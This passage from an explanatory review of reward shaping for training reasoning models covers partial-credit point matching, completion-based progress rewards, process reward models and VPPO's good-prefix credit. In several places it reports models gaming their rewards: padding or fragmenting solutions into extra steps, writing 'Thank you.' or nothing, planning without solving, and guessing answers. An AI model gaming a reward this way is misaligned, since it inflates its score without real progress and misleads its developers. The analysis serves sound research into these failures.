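In tasks with natural turns, each turn is a segment. In other tasks, Fu and colleagues divide the token limit into four equal parts, so segments cover the same number of tokens in every attempt. An attempt cannot lose a point it has reached. It gains reward until it reaches the answer or goes wrong.

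This reward keeps its potential at the end of a failed attempt, so a group in which every attempt is wrong still provides a training signal. But this also brings back the problem in Grześ's example. Suppose the reference solution has six points, the last of which is the answer. One attempt matches the first five points and then fails, while another reaches the answer by a direct route and matches only the last point. Their raw counts are 5 and 1, so the failed attempt earns more than the correct one.

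Counting every point as reached once an attempt reaches the answer prevents this, so the direct route now earns 6. Fu and colleagues do the same for intermediate points, counting each one as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it.

With this rule, the reward has the same best policies as a final-answer reward if some policy always reaches the answer. The segment rewards telescope to the number of points reached at the end, since the count starts at zero. That number is at most n, the number of points on the list, and equals n only if the attempt reaches the answer. The policies with the highest expected reward are therefore exactly those that always reach the answer, as with a final-answer reward.

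When no policy always succeeds, partial credit can favor a method that never reaches the answer. Suppose the model can choose between a risky method that reaches the answer half the time and otherwise reaches no points, and a safe method that always reaches five of the six points but never the answer. The risky method's average reward is 3 and the safe method's is 5, so partial credit favors the safe one. A short token limit can create this situation by leaving the model no room to finish.

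Training also differs from the proof in two ways. First, the proof concerns an attempt's total, whereas training credits each segment for its own points, so groundwork that helps a later segment may earn little. Second, the language model that works out which points make others redundant is instructed not to let a final answer replace specific derivations or case analyses, so a correct answer to a real mathematics problem may earn less than full marks.

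### How partial credit changes the noise in training

Fu and colleagues also analyze how reliably a single attempt moves training in the right direction. They measure this by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average update divided by the standard deviation of updates across attempts. They assume that the model reaches each of n points with the same probability p, provided it has reached that point's prerequisites.

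| Reward | Growth of the ratio with n | Value at n = 24, p = 0.9 | Value at n = 96, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | p^(n/2) | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Share of points, credited to the whole attempt | 1/√n | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Points credited by segment, each point depending on the last | constant | unchanged | unchanged |
| Points credited by segment, all points independent | √n | 4.9 | 9.8 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so values can be compared within a row but not between rows. A final-answer reward gives information only when every point succeeds, which happens in 8% of attempts at n = 24 and 0.004% at n = 96. Sharing one partial score across the whole attempt avoids this sharp drop, but the tokens in each segment also get credit or blame for what happened in the other segments. Crediting segments separately removes most of this noise.

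Averaging over more attempts improves the ratio only with the square root of their number. Reaching the same ratio with 96 points instead of 24 therefore requires about 2,000 times as many attempts with a final-answer reward, four times as many with a shared partial score, and a quarter as many with segment credit and independent points.

Segment credit has a smaller advantage when the dependencies are more complex. If many points become reachable through one unlikely step, the ratio for segment credit can also fall as 1/√n. The analysis uses raw rewards, without GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. That subtraction reduces the noise in a shared partial score, so the second row is probably too pessimistic for GRPO. Subtracting the mean does little for the final-answer reward, which is weak because success is rare.

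Fu and colleagues tested the two simple patterns on artificial tasks. In one, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved a series of unrelated arithmetic puzzles. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter model applied a series of operations to a matrix, with each operation acting on the previous result. Segment credit beat both the shared partial score and the final-answer reward on both tasks. Its lead over the final-answer reward grew as the tasks got longer, but more slowly on the matrix task, as the theorem predicts.

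### Results of point matching on word problems

GSM-Infinite is a program that generates word problems of adjustable length. Fu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on problems of three lengths, measured by n, the number of operations needed. They gave each method 400 million training tokens.

| What the training rewards | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
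| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Agreement with a copy of the model that sees the solution | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Segments that a language model judges correct | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, segment credit did slightly worse than the final-answer reward. At n = 16 it did about five times as well, and at n = 24 it was the only method to reach 10%. Rewarding segments that a judge considered correct did poorly at every length. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the correctness judge was given each segment without the definitions and notation introduced earlier, while the point-matching judge was given everything up to that point.

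The gain at n = 24 also depended on two training details. Fu and colleagues normally added the final-answer reward to every segment's reward, and without it the success rate fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, close to the model's starting rate. They also skipped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and restoring it lowered the rate to 7.1%. A designer who adds point matching to ordinary GRPO without these changes could easily conclude that point matching does not work.

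The method also relies on language models to list and recognize the points. On 32 GSM-Infinite problems at each length, four models recovered 94% to 99.7% of the true points, and a 4-billion-parameter model did as well as larger ones. The paper gives identical figures for recovering the links between points, which suggests a copying error.

Fu and colleagues chose the judge's instructions by giving the model opening portions of reference solutions and checking whether its success rate rose with the judge's count. The rank correlation was 0.856 with their instructions and 0.768 with ordinary grading instructions. A designer can use the same check on problems without labels for each step.

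### Results on competition mathematics

For a more realistic test, Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult competition problems with solutions written by a Gemini model. Attempts were limited to about 8,000 tokens in training and about 16,000 in testing. They reported both single-attempt accuracy and pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

The results were mixed. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, the model trained with point matching had a single-attempt accuracy of 53.5%, above the starting model's 51.0% but below the 56.0% reached with a final-answer reward. Its pass@8 was 74.8%, against 72.7% with the final-answer reward. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), point matching did better than the final-answer reward on both single-attempt accuracy (37.9% to 35.4%) and pass@8 (59.8% to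 55.6%). The AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, more than either AIME difference between the two rewards.

The clearest gains came on 382 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. Fu and colleagues kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve after reading ten paragraphs of the solution, so these were extremely hard for it but not impossible. They trained with a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and tested with a limit of about 16,000.

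| Training method | Token limit in training | Single attempt | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Final answer | 4,000 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Final answer, with the start of the solution given as a hint | 4,000 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points, only in the reference order | 4,000 | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Points, without full credit for reaching the answer | 4,000 | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points, full method | 4,000 | 3.5% | 14.8% |
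| Points, without full credit for reaching the answer | 8,000 | 4.1% | 11.7% |
| Points, full method | 8,000 | 3.9% | 12.5% |

With point matching, about 95% of attempts contributed to training, compared with 0.2% with a final-answer reward. Success rates are still low. The test problems appear to be the ones the model trained on, so the gains may partly come from learning the solutions to those problems.

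Requiring the model to reach the points in the reference order removed nearly all the benefit, perhaps because it could not reach some of them by the reference route. Counting skipped points as reached helped a lot at the shorter limit but made little difference at the longer one.

The longer training limit lowered pass@8 from 14.8% to 12.5%, although single-attempt accuracy rose slightly. Fu and colleagues found that the model trained with the longer limit had begun to write short attempts and guess at answers. They suspect that the longer limit gave the model just enough room to reach the answer, so rushing toward it raised the reward. At 4,000 tokens the model almost never finished, so nearly all of its reward came from intermediate points and rushing offered no advantage. They have not tested this explanation directly.

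### Estimating progress by finishing the solution many times

The other main source of a potential needs only the correct answer. The model stops partway through an attempt, then completes it several times from that point:

potential = completions with the right answer ÷ completions tried

In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues used completions to assess steps without human labels. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues then proposed rewarding steps for progress, defined as the change a step makes to the chance of eventual success. Fu and colleagues cite *Rewarding Progress* for the point that logically correct steps do not always bring a model closer to the answer. For example, a true but irrelevant calculation does not change the chance of success.

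Estimates from a few completions are noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of success both before and after a step, and a designer samples five completions at each point, the two estimates will differ about 75% of the time by chance alone. More completions reduce the noise but take more compute. The estimates also give no signal when the model never succeeds, as on Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding puzzle.

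### Rewarding steps that make the answer easier to reach

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, used completions to shorten reasoning. Models trained on final answers often keep checking and rechecking after they have done the useful work. The method, VSRM, divides an attempt at words such as "however", "so" and "wait", which often mark the start of a new step. At each division it inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and the model writes five answers from what it has so far. If A_i is the share of correct answers at division i, then

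reward for a step = A_i − A_(i−1)

Many steps leave this share unchanged and would otherwise earn nothing. VSRM therefore credits them with the next change within four steps, multiplied by 0.7 for each step of distance. Suppose the share of correct answers runs 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8. The third step earns 0.6, the second 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the first 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.29. VSRM spreads a fall in the share backward in the same way, as a penalty.

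These rewards total 1.31, although the potential rose by only 0.6, so they no longer telescope and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. A model could in principle earn more by putting a few idle steps before a useful one. In practice, the look-ahead made attempts shorter. The averages below are calculated from results that Yue and colleagues report on six mathematics benchmarks. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and was trained with proximal policy optimization, the predecessor of GRPO.

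| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.7% | 9,127 |
| Final answer and format | 46.0% | 7,675 |
| Plus changes in success rate | 45.5% | 5,820 |
| Plus look-ahead (full VSRM) | 46.2% | 4,502 |

VSRM halved the length of attempts with almost no effect on accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, used as a rough judge, flagged needless struggling in 312 of 500 responses from the starting model and 126 after training. On a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, VSRM again shortened attempts, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 1.5 points. The evidence therefore supports using VSRM to save compute after training, but there is little sign that it makes a model better at solving problems.

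Training takes much more compute. Each attempt has 10 to 20 divisions, so it requires 50 to 100 extra answers of up to 768 tokens each. Yue and colleagues report about 20 minutes per training step on eight A100 processors. They compared methods after equal numbers of training steps, which doesn't account for the extra compute.

### Adding a charge for length

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar potential but makes the extra answers much shorter. It splits an attempt into 8 or 16 segments at places where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. At each boundary it samples eight answers of at most 16 tokens each, so the potential measures whether the model can produce the answer almost immediately. With eight segments, this adds about 1,000 tokens to an attempt that can run to 8,192.

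The credit for a segment combines the final-answer reward with a discounted rise in potential:

credit = final-answer reward + 0.3 × (γ × potential after − potential before)

Here γ falls from 1 toward a minimum of 0.9 as the segment gets longer. The discount penalizes length, and the penalty is larger when the potential is already high. For example, if a segment raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8, the term in brackets is 0.25 with γ = 1 and 0.16 with γ = 0.9. Early in a solution, when the potential is near zero, the penalty for a long segment is very small, but a long segment that adds little to a nearly finished solution makes the term negative.

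Too steep a discount would penalize useful steps. At γ = 0.7, the same segment's term is −0.01, despite the large improvement. Ai and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they allowed γ to fall that far. With eight samples, the potential can rise from 7/8 to 1, so γ has to stay above 0.875 for every measured improvement to receive a positive term. A discount that varies with length also breaks the original guarantee. Ai and colleagues instead prove that every correct attempt receives a higher total reward than every incorrect one, as long as the weight on the potential is below 0.5.

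SHAPE then adjusts credit within each segment, giving more to tokens the model was uncertain about. Ai and colleagues compared the full method with GRPO and with meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), an earlier method that also rewards progress. The table gives average accuracy and length on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
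| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE scored about three points higher than GRPO on each model while using 23% to 32% fewer tokens. Although the models had trained only on mathematics, the SHAPE versions also beat the GRPO versions by 2.3 to 3.2 points on a programming benchmark. Since SHAPE changes several things at once, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the potential.

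The compute needed for training is also uncertain. Ai and colleagues report that SHAPE took 1.17 times as much compute with eight segments as with one, but both versions are SHAPE, so this ratio doesn't show how its compute compares with GRPO's. Accuracy stopped improving beyond eight segments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Generating short answers avoids most of the extra compute that made the continuation methods do poorly in Singh and colleagues' equal-compute tests, but neither SHAPE nor VSRM has been tested this way.

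The comparison with MRT raises a question about how to define progress. MRT gives each segment

credit = final-answer reward + weight × (final-answer reward − potential before)

The term in brackets is the credit derived earlier for shaping with a potential of zero at the end. Ai and colleagues object that this credit ignores the potential after the segment, so a model could earn a larger bonus by first lowering its potential and then recovering. In their training runs, drops in potential became less common with SHAPE but suddenly more common late in the run with MRT.

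That pattern fits their explanation but does not establish it. If the potential is the true chance of success when the model continues reasoning, the final-answer reward equals, on average, the potential after the segment. The two kinds of credit then agree on average, apart from SHAPE's length penalty, and both penalize a segment that lowers the chance of success. The objection is stronger when the potential measures whether the model can answer immediately, because a model can be following a sound approach and still be far from stating the answer.

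Ai and colleagues also argue that progress from a weak position deserves more credit. In their training data, a given rise in potential was more strongly associated with final success when it began at or below 0.25 (slope of about 0.65) than when it began at or above 0.5 (slope of about 0.55). However, they removed large drops from only the first group, which makes the difference hard to interpret.

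### Why a high success rate does not make a step valid

A potential based on completions measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer, not whether its reasoning so far is correct. The two often agree. For example, after attempt B writes 90 × 2 = 190, most completions will carry the mistake through to a profit of $90, so the potential falls at that step.

An invalid step can earn a positive reward when the model can recover from it. Suppose the model writes 96 − 6 = 88, as in attempt C, and then completes the solution eight times. Four completions correct the error, two make the second error that cancels the first, and two give a wrong answer, so the potential is 6/8. If it was 5/8 before the subtraction, the invalid step earns a positive reward. The cancelling error earns even more, because it raises the potential from 6/8 to nearly 1.

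Uesato and colleagues' face-mask example has the same structure. After the invalid step, the model already has the correct answer, so almost every completion will succeed. Asking for an immediate answer also lets a model earn undeserved credit by remembering or guessing it, whatever the model has written. Valid steps can also lose credit. If the model correctly begins a method it seldom finishes, its chance of success falls, so training discourages the method even if a stronger model could complete it.

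Point matching has a related weakness. Fu and colleagues instruct their judge to mark whether a result is correct and to ignore whether the reasoning behind it was sound, so a correct result that follows from two errors counts as progress.

The shaping theorem doesn't rule out flawed chains that reach the right answer, because they already earn full marks under the final-answer reward, and the theorem preserves that reward's best policies. The experiments are also of little help, because Yue and colleagues counted needless steps and Ai and colleagues measured accuracy and length, but neither team checked whether the steps in correct solutions were valid. Checking this requires judging the steps themselves, starting with where the first error occurs.

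## Giving credit up to the first wrong step

A process reward model (PRM) scores the correctness of each step in a solution rather than the result the steps lead to. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, then training the model on labeled steps. At the end of each step in a new solution, the PRM outputs a number that is roughly the probability that the step is correct. This score depends only on the text so far, so later steps can't change it.

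### Turning step scores into a reward

A designer has to decide how to turn the list of scores into a reward. The simplest options are to take their sum, mean, product or minimum. The table below shows the result of each for the pens problem, using invented scores of 0.9 for a step that looks right, 0.1 for one that looks wrong, and 0.95 for an opening remark such as "Let's work through this carefully", which contains nothing that could be wrong.

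| What the model writes | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, four correct steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| Attempt A, split into eight correct steps | 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| Attempt B, two steps that look right and two that look wrong | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| Attempt B, plus eight correct restatements | 9.2 | 0.77 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| The opening remark alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

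Extra steps raise the sum, so padding lifts B from well below A to far above it. Splitting steps doesn't raise the mean, but padding still does by diluting B's errors. Padding doesn't raise the product or the minimum, although the product penalizes a correct solution for having more steps. The remark that solves nothing gets the best score under the mean, the product and the minimum.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue for using the minimum. When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its worst step, but in reinforcement learning they usually credit each step with the sum of the scores from that step on. Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking that PRMs cause. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. Suppose it scores attempt B as follows.

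| | Pens bought | Pens sold | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Credit using the sum | +0.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Credit using the minimum | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

With the minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and the steps after it get nothing. This takes only a small change to existing code. Each score is multiplied by a weight, and the program then adds up the results as before:

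weight of a step = exp(−score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(−score ÷ T) over all steps

With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, B's worst step gets 98% of the weight.

In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with the sum collapsed at training step 25. Preparatory steps scored well and attempts at a solution often scored badly, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, its average on five mathematics tests was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, PRM scores alone raised the average to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a final-answer reward. Training with the minimum also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps as the final-answer reward needed.

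Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the combined version's lead over the other two comes from one 40-problem test, on which it scored 82.5% and they each scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, all three versions average between 45% and 46%.

Using the minimum eventually led the model to write "Thank you." or nothing at all, starting after about 270 steps of training on PRM scores alone. The minimum also treats correct early steps much as a final-answer reward does. In the example, B's two correct steps get the same −0.7 as its error.

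The product makes more sense if each number is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying them then gives the chance that every step so far is right. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to estimate h, the chance that a step is wrong given that all the earlier ones were right, and rewarded each step with log(1 − h). These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product. None of them is positive, so an extra step can't raise the total.

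A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward, without answer checks, averaged 48.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 42.2% for the minimum and 36.9% for an ordinary PRM. However, the scores are noisy. Adding answer checks should help, but it lowered the score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME from 43.3% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues also appeal to the shaping theorem, but its guarantee does not apply because their potential does not return to zero at the end of an attempt.

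A designer can also leave the scores separate. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write tests that expose bugs in programs. Every attempt has the same three stages, in which the model analyzes the bug, designs an input and predicts the correct output. The method compares each stage only with the same stage in the group's other attempts, so writing more steps brings no advantage. The 7-billion-parameter version produced a valid bug-exposing test on 28.83% of held-out tasks, compared with 25.86% for the best earlier method, though a second change to the training also contributed. Solutions to mathematics problems rarely share the same stages, which limits where this approach can work.

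### Why the first error is easier to define

After a solution's first error, it is often unclear how to score the later steps. In attempt B, the step after 90 × 2 = 190 subtracts 100 and gets 90. The subtraction is valid but the profit is wrong, so two careful graders could disagree about that step. They would still agree that the first error is the multiplication.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formalizes this by counting an opening portion of a solution as correct if it contains no error. When a portion contains an error, every longer portion does too, so the label changes at most once. Labeling every portion accurately is therefore the same as finding the first error.

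Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned this task into a widely used test, *ProcessBench*. They collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared every step correct. If the first three experts disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, so the test may leave out some of the most debatable errors.

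To test a PRM, an experimenter chooses a threshold and treats the first step that scores below it as the error. ProcessBench reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. A model scores 0 if it reports an error in every solution or in none.

A PRM trained on labels from *Math-Shepherd*, which come from sampled completions, averaged 31.5. Zheng and colleagues trained another PRM on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and it averaged 56.5. They suggest that completion-based labels suit only the model that wrote the completions, and that such labels are inaccurate when a flawed solution reaches the right answer. The two PRMs also started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to find the error, scored 87.9.

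Those scores are two years old, but some PRMs from that period remain competitive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result in its comparison.

### How much of a failed attempt is sound

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM only to find the first error. They call the steps before that error the good prefix, and first measured its length in 3,000 failed attempts from the early training of a 4-billion-parameter model. In 88% of these attempts, at least one correct step came before the first error. The good prefix averaged 34% of the steps, with a median of 29%.

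Liu and colleagues then tested whether these prefixes were useful. They had the model make 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. They cut each failed attempt at its first error and had the model continue 32 times from the remaining prefix. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. On only one problem did an original attempt succeed while every continuation failed.

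This comparison favors the prefixes, because a problem with 32 failed attempts could receive up to 1,024 continuations. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 9% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,024. So the model might have solved some of the eight problems with more attempts from scratch. Still, the experiment shows that many failed attempts were recoverable just before their first error.

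### Rewarding the good prefix

Liu and colleagues' training method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), prompts the model to number its steps and uses a program to check the final answer. Every token of a correct attempt gets a value of 1. For a failed attempt, a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Tokens before the error get 0.5, and tokens from the error onward get 0. Running the PRM makes each training step take about 1.1 times as long, a small increase compared with sampling completions.

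Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers.

| Threshold | Exact step | Too early | Too late | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 34.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

Liu and colleagues were most concerned about finding the error too late, because VPPO then rewards wrong steps. If the PRM finds no error in a failed attempt, VPPO gives the attempt no credit. If the PRM places the error too early, the remaining correct steps get the same penalty as the error, although Liu and colleagues regard this as harmless because the steps that get credit are still correct. At a threshold of 0.8, the error is placed too early in a quarter of failed solutions.

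To get the advantages, VPPO averages the token values within each attempt, then takes the mean of those averages across the group and subtracts it from every token's value:

advantage of a token = value of the token − mean of the attempts' averages

Suppose the four steps in each attempt at the pens problem are equally long. A and C reach the right answer, so both average 1. B has two correct steps out of four and averages 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. D's first step is wrong, so it averages 0. The group mean is (1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5625.

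| Attempt | Pens bought | Pens sold | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4375 | +0.4375 | +0.4375 | +0.4375 |
| B | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 | −0.5625 |
| C | +0.4375 | +0.4375 | +0.4375 | +0.4375 |
| D | −0.5625 | −0.5625 | −0.5625 | −0.5625 |

B's good prefix still gets a slightly negative advantage. An optional floor sets any negative advantage in a good prefix to zero, so the advantage becomes 0 for B's first two steps and stays at −0.5625 for its last two. Liu and colleagues used the floor for a model that had already learned to follow instructions, but not for base models, which have had only general pretraining.

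VPPO never checks attempts with correct answers, so C still gets full credit despite its two errors. On the second step, the incorrect 88 gets a total of +0.4375, more than the +0.375 for the correct 90. With the floor, they tie. Attempts that reach the correct answer despite errors are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, the experts found errors in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest olympiad-level set.

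VPPO also skips GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In an all-wrong group with two attempts like B and two like D, the averages are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.125. The good prefix in each attempt like B gets +0.375 and everything else gets −0.125, so the group now provides a training signal. The standard deviation is also 0.125, and dividing by it would turn the prefix's +0.375 into +3, more than any correct attempt in a group of eight can get under ordinary GRPO.

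### Effects on exploration

Liu and colleagues describe two situations in which VPPO should help. In the first, a correct and a failed attempt take different routes. One example asks for the limit of (e^x − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. The correct attempt differentiates the top and bottom twice and gets 1. The other expands e^x and cos x as series, which would also work, but combines the terms incorrectly and gets 3/2. A final-answer reward discourages the whole series approach. VPPO aims to preserve the correct steps at the start and discourage only what follows the mistake, so the model is more likely to try a different continuation from the same point.

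In the second situation, both attempts begin the same way and diverge later. A final-answer reward credits the shared steps in one attempt and penalizes them in the other, and VPPO removes most of that penalty.

The diagrams in *Save the Good Prefix* show the failed attempt's good prefix with a positive advantage in both cases. The advantage can't be positive with one correct attempt out of two and a prefix value of 0.5, because the group mean is already above 0.5. The floor would raise the advantage to zero at most. If good prefixes average a third of a failed attempt, they get a positive advantage only when fewer than about 40% of the attempts succeed. VPPO therefore reinforces good prefixes on hard problems, but on easier ones it mostly just keeps them from being penalized.

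A theorem in the same paper shows how large the benefit could be. It applies to a problem with H steps, two options at each step, and only one sequence that leads to the answer. The model starts by choosing at random. With a final-answer reward, the expected number of attempts needed to learn the sequence is at least on the order of 2^H ÷ H. With credit for good prefixes, it is at most on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For H = 20, a random attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so a final-answer reward almost never gives the model anything to learn from. With prefix credit, half of all random attempts earn credit for the first step, and the model can then work on the second.

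The proof assumes a perfect detector that ends the good prefix as soon as an attempt leaves the one successful sequence. A PRM checks only whether steps are valid, so in real problems VPPO can also reinforce valid steps that don't lead to a solution.

### Accuracy and pass@k

Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems and compared VPPO with GRPO and two methods that combine the step scores into one number per attempt. The first, Mixed, weights the mean PRM score at 80% and the final answer at 20%. The second, RTS, rewards a failed attempt more when a larger share of its steps come before the first error. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

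| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without division | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO had the best average on all three models. It led GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, but part of that lead comes from not dividing by the standard deviation. When GRPO also skips the division, the lead shrinks to 1.0 to 1.5 points. Restoring the division in VPPO lowered its average by 0.6 to 2.1 points, which put it below GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model.

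VPPO did not come first in 5 of 24 comparisons on individual tests, and it trailed GRPO in three of those. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its lead shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.5 without the 2025 HMMT, where VPPO scored 12.9% and GRPO 5.4%. Liu and colleagues also appear to have decided whether to use the floor by comparing results on these same tests, which slightly favors VPPO. The floor changed the averages by 0.7 to 0.8 points.

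Mixed did worse than GRPO on every model. RTS beat GRPO only on Qwen3-4B, the one model already trained to follow instructions. With the settings that Liu and colleagues report for RTS, a failed attempt gets a reward of at most about 0.00005, so RTS hardly differs from GRPO when a group contains a correct attempt. It can have a large effect only when every attempt in a group is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies tiny differences in reward. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a larger reward for the whole attempt would compare with VPPO.

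Pass@k is a better measure of whether VPPO retains more ways to solve a problem. The next table combines results from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and includes PassK, a method that trains directly for pass@k.

| Starting model | GRPO, k = 8 | PassK, k = 8 | VPPO, k = 8 | GRPO, k = 128 | PassK, k = 128 | VPPO, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.8% | 24.9% | 32.3% | 49.9% | 54.6% | 53.4% |
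| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.2% | 35.3% | 33.1% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2% | 44.0% | 47.3% | 68.1% | 68.8% | 70.6% |

VPPO beat GRPO by 2.5 to 6.6 points on all three models at k = 128, but was slightly behind on Qwen3-4B at k = 8 and k = 16. PassK did better than VPPO on the 8-billion-parameter model for k between 4 and 64, but had lower single-attempt accuracy on all three models.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, prefix rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 performed almost equally, with averages of 35.3% or 35.4%. At 0.9 the average fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's, perhaps because a long failed attempt could then receive nearly as much reward as a correct one.

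### How the model enlarged its good prefix

The first version of VPPO rewarded every token before the first wrong step, and a program identified steps only by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. During training, the model began dividing its work into more and more steps, which increased its reward without improving its reasoning.

Suppose a 100-token passage of reasoning goes wrong at its 81st token. If the model writes the passage as a single step, none of its tokens earn credit, but if the model splits it into ten steps of 10 tokens each, the first eight steps join the good prefix and their 80 tokens earn credit. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model trained this way used 26 numbered steps on an algebra problem, with separate steps for "Isolate x" and "Factor out x". A model trained with their later version used four steps, and both models answered correctly.

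Splitting steps does help locate the error more precisely. Even with the inflated steps, this first version averaged 34.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 33.7% for GRPO. But the model was learning to write long, fragmented solutions, and the change in step count didn't show whether its reasoning had improved.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to stop the reward before the error by trimming tokens from the end of the good prefix. Trimming a tenth of the attempt's length gave an average of 34.5%, trimming 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and trimming as many tokens as the prompt contained gave 35.4%. They used the last method for their main results, and it kept the number of steps roughly stable.

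They explain that small steps added near the error now fall in the trimmed part and no longer earn credit. This is only partly right, because if the prefix is longer than the trim, splitting the 100-token step still moves the end of the rewarded part 80 tokens further on. However, those tokens belong to earlier work, and the new step labels near the error are trimmed, so the update does not reinforce them. Splits made well before the error can still earn credit.

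Trimming also removes credit for correct work. The pens problem is about 40 tokens long, and B's two correct calculations could easily take fewer, in which case VPPO would treat B exactly like D. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount to trim may differ between tasks and that the method still depends on labels the model writes. A program that divided attempts without using those labels would remove the most direct way to inflate the count.

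### When a correct opening is not enough

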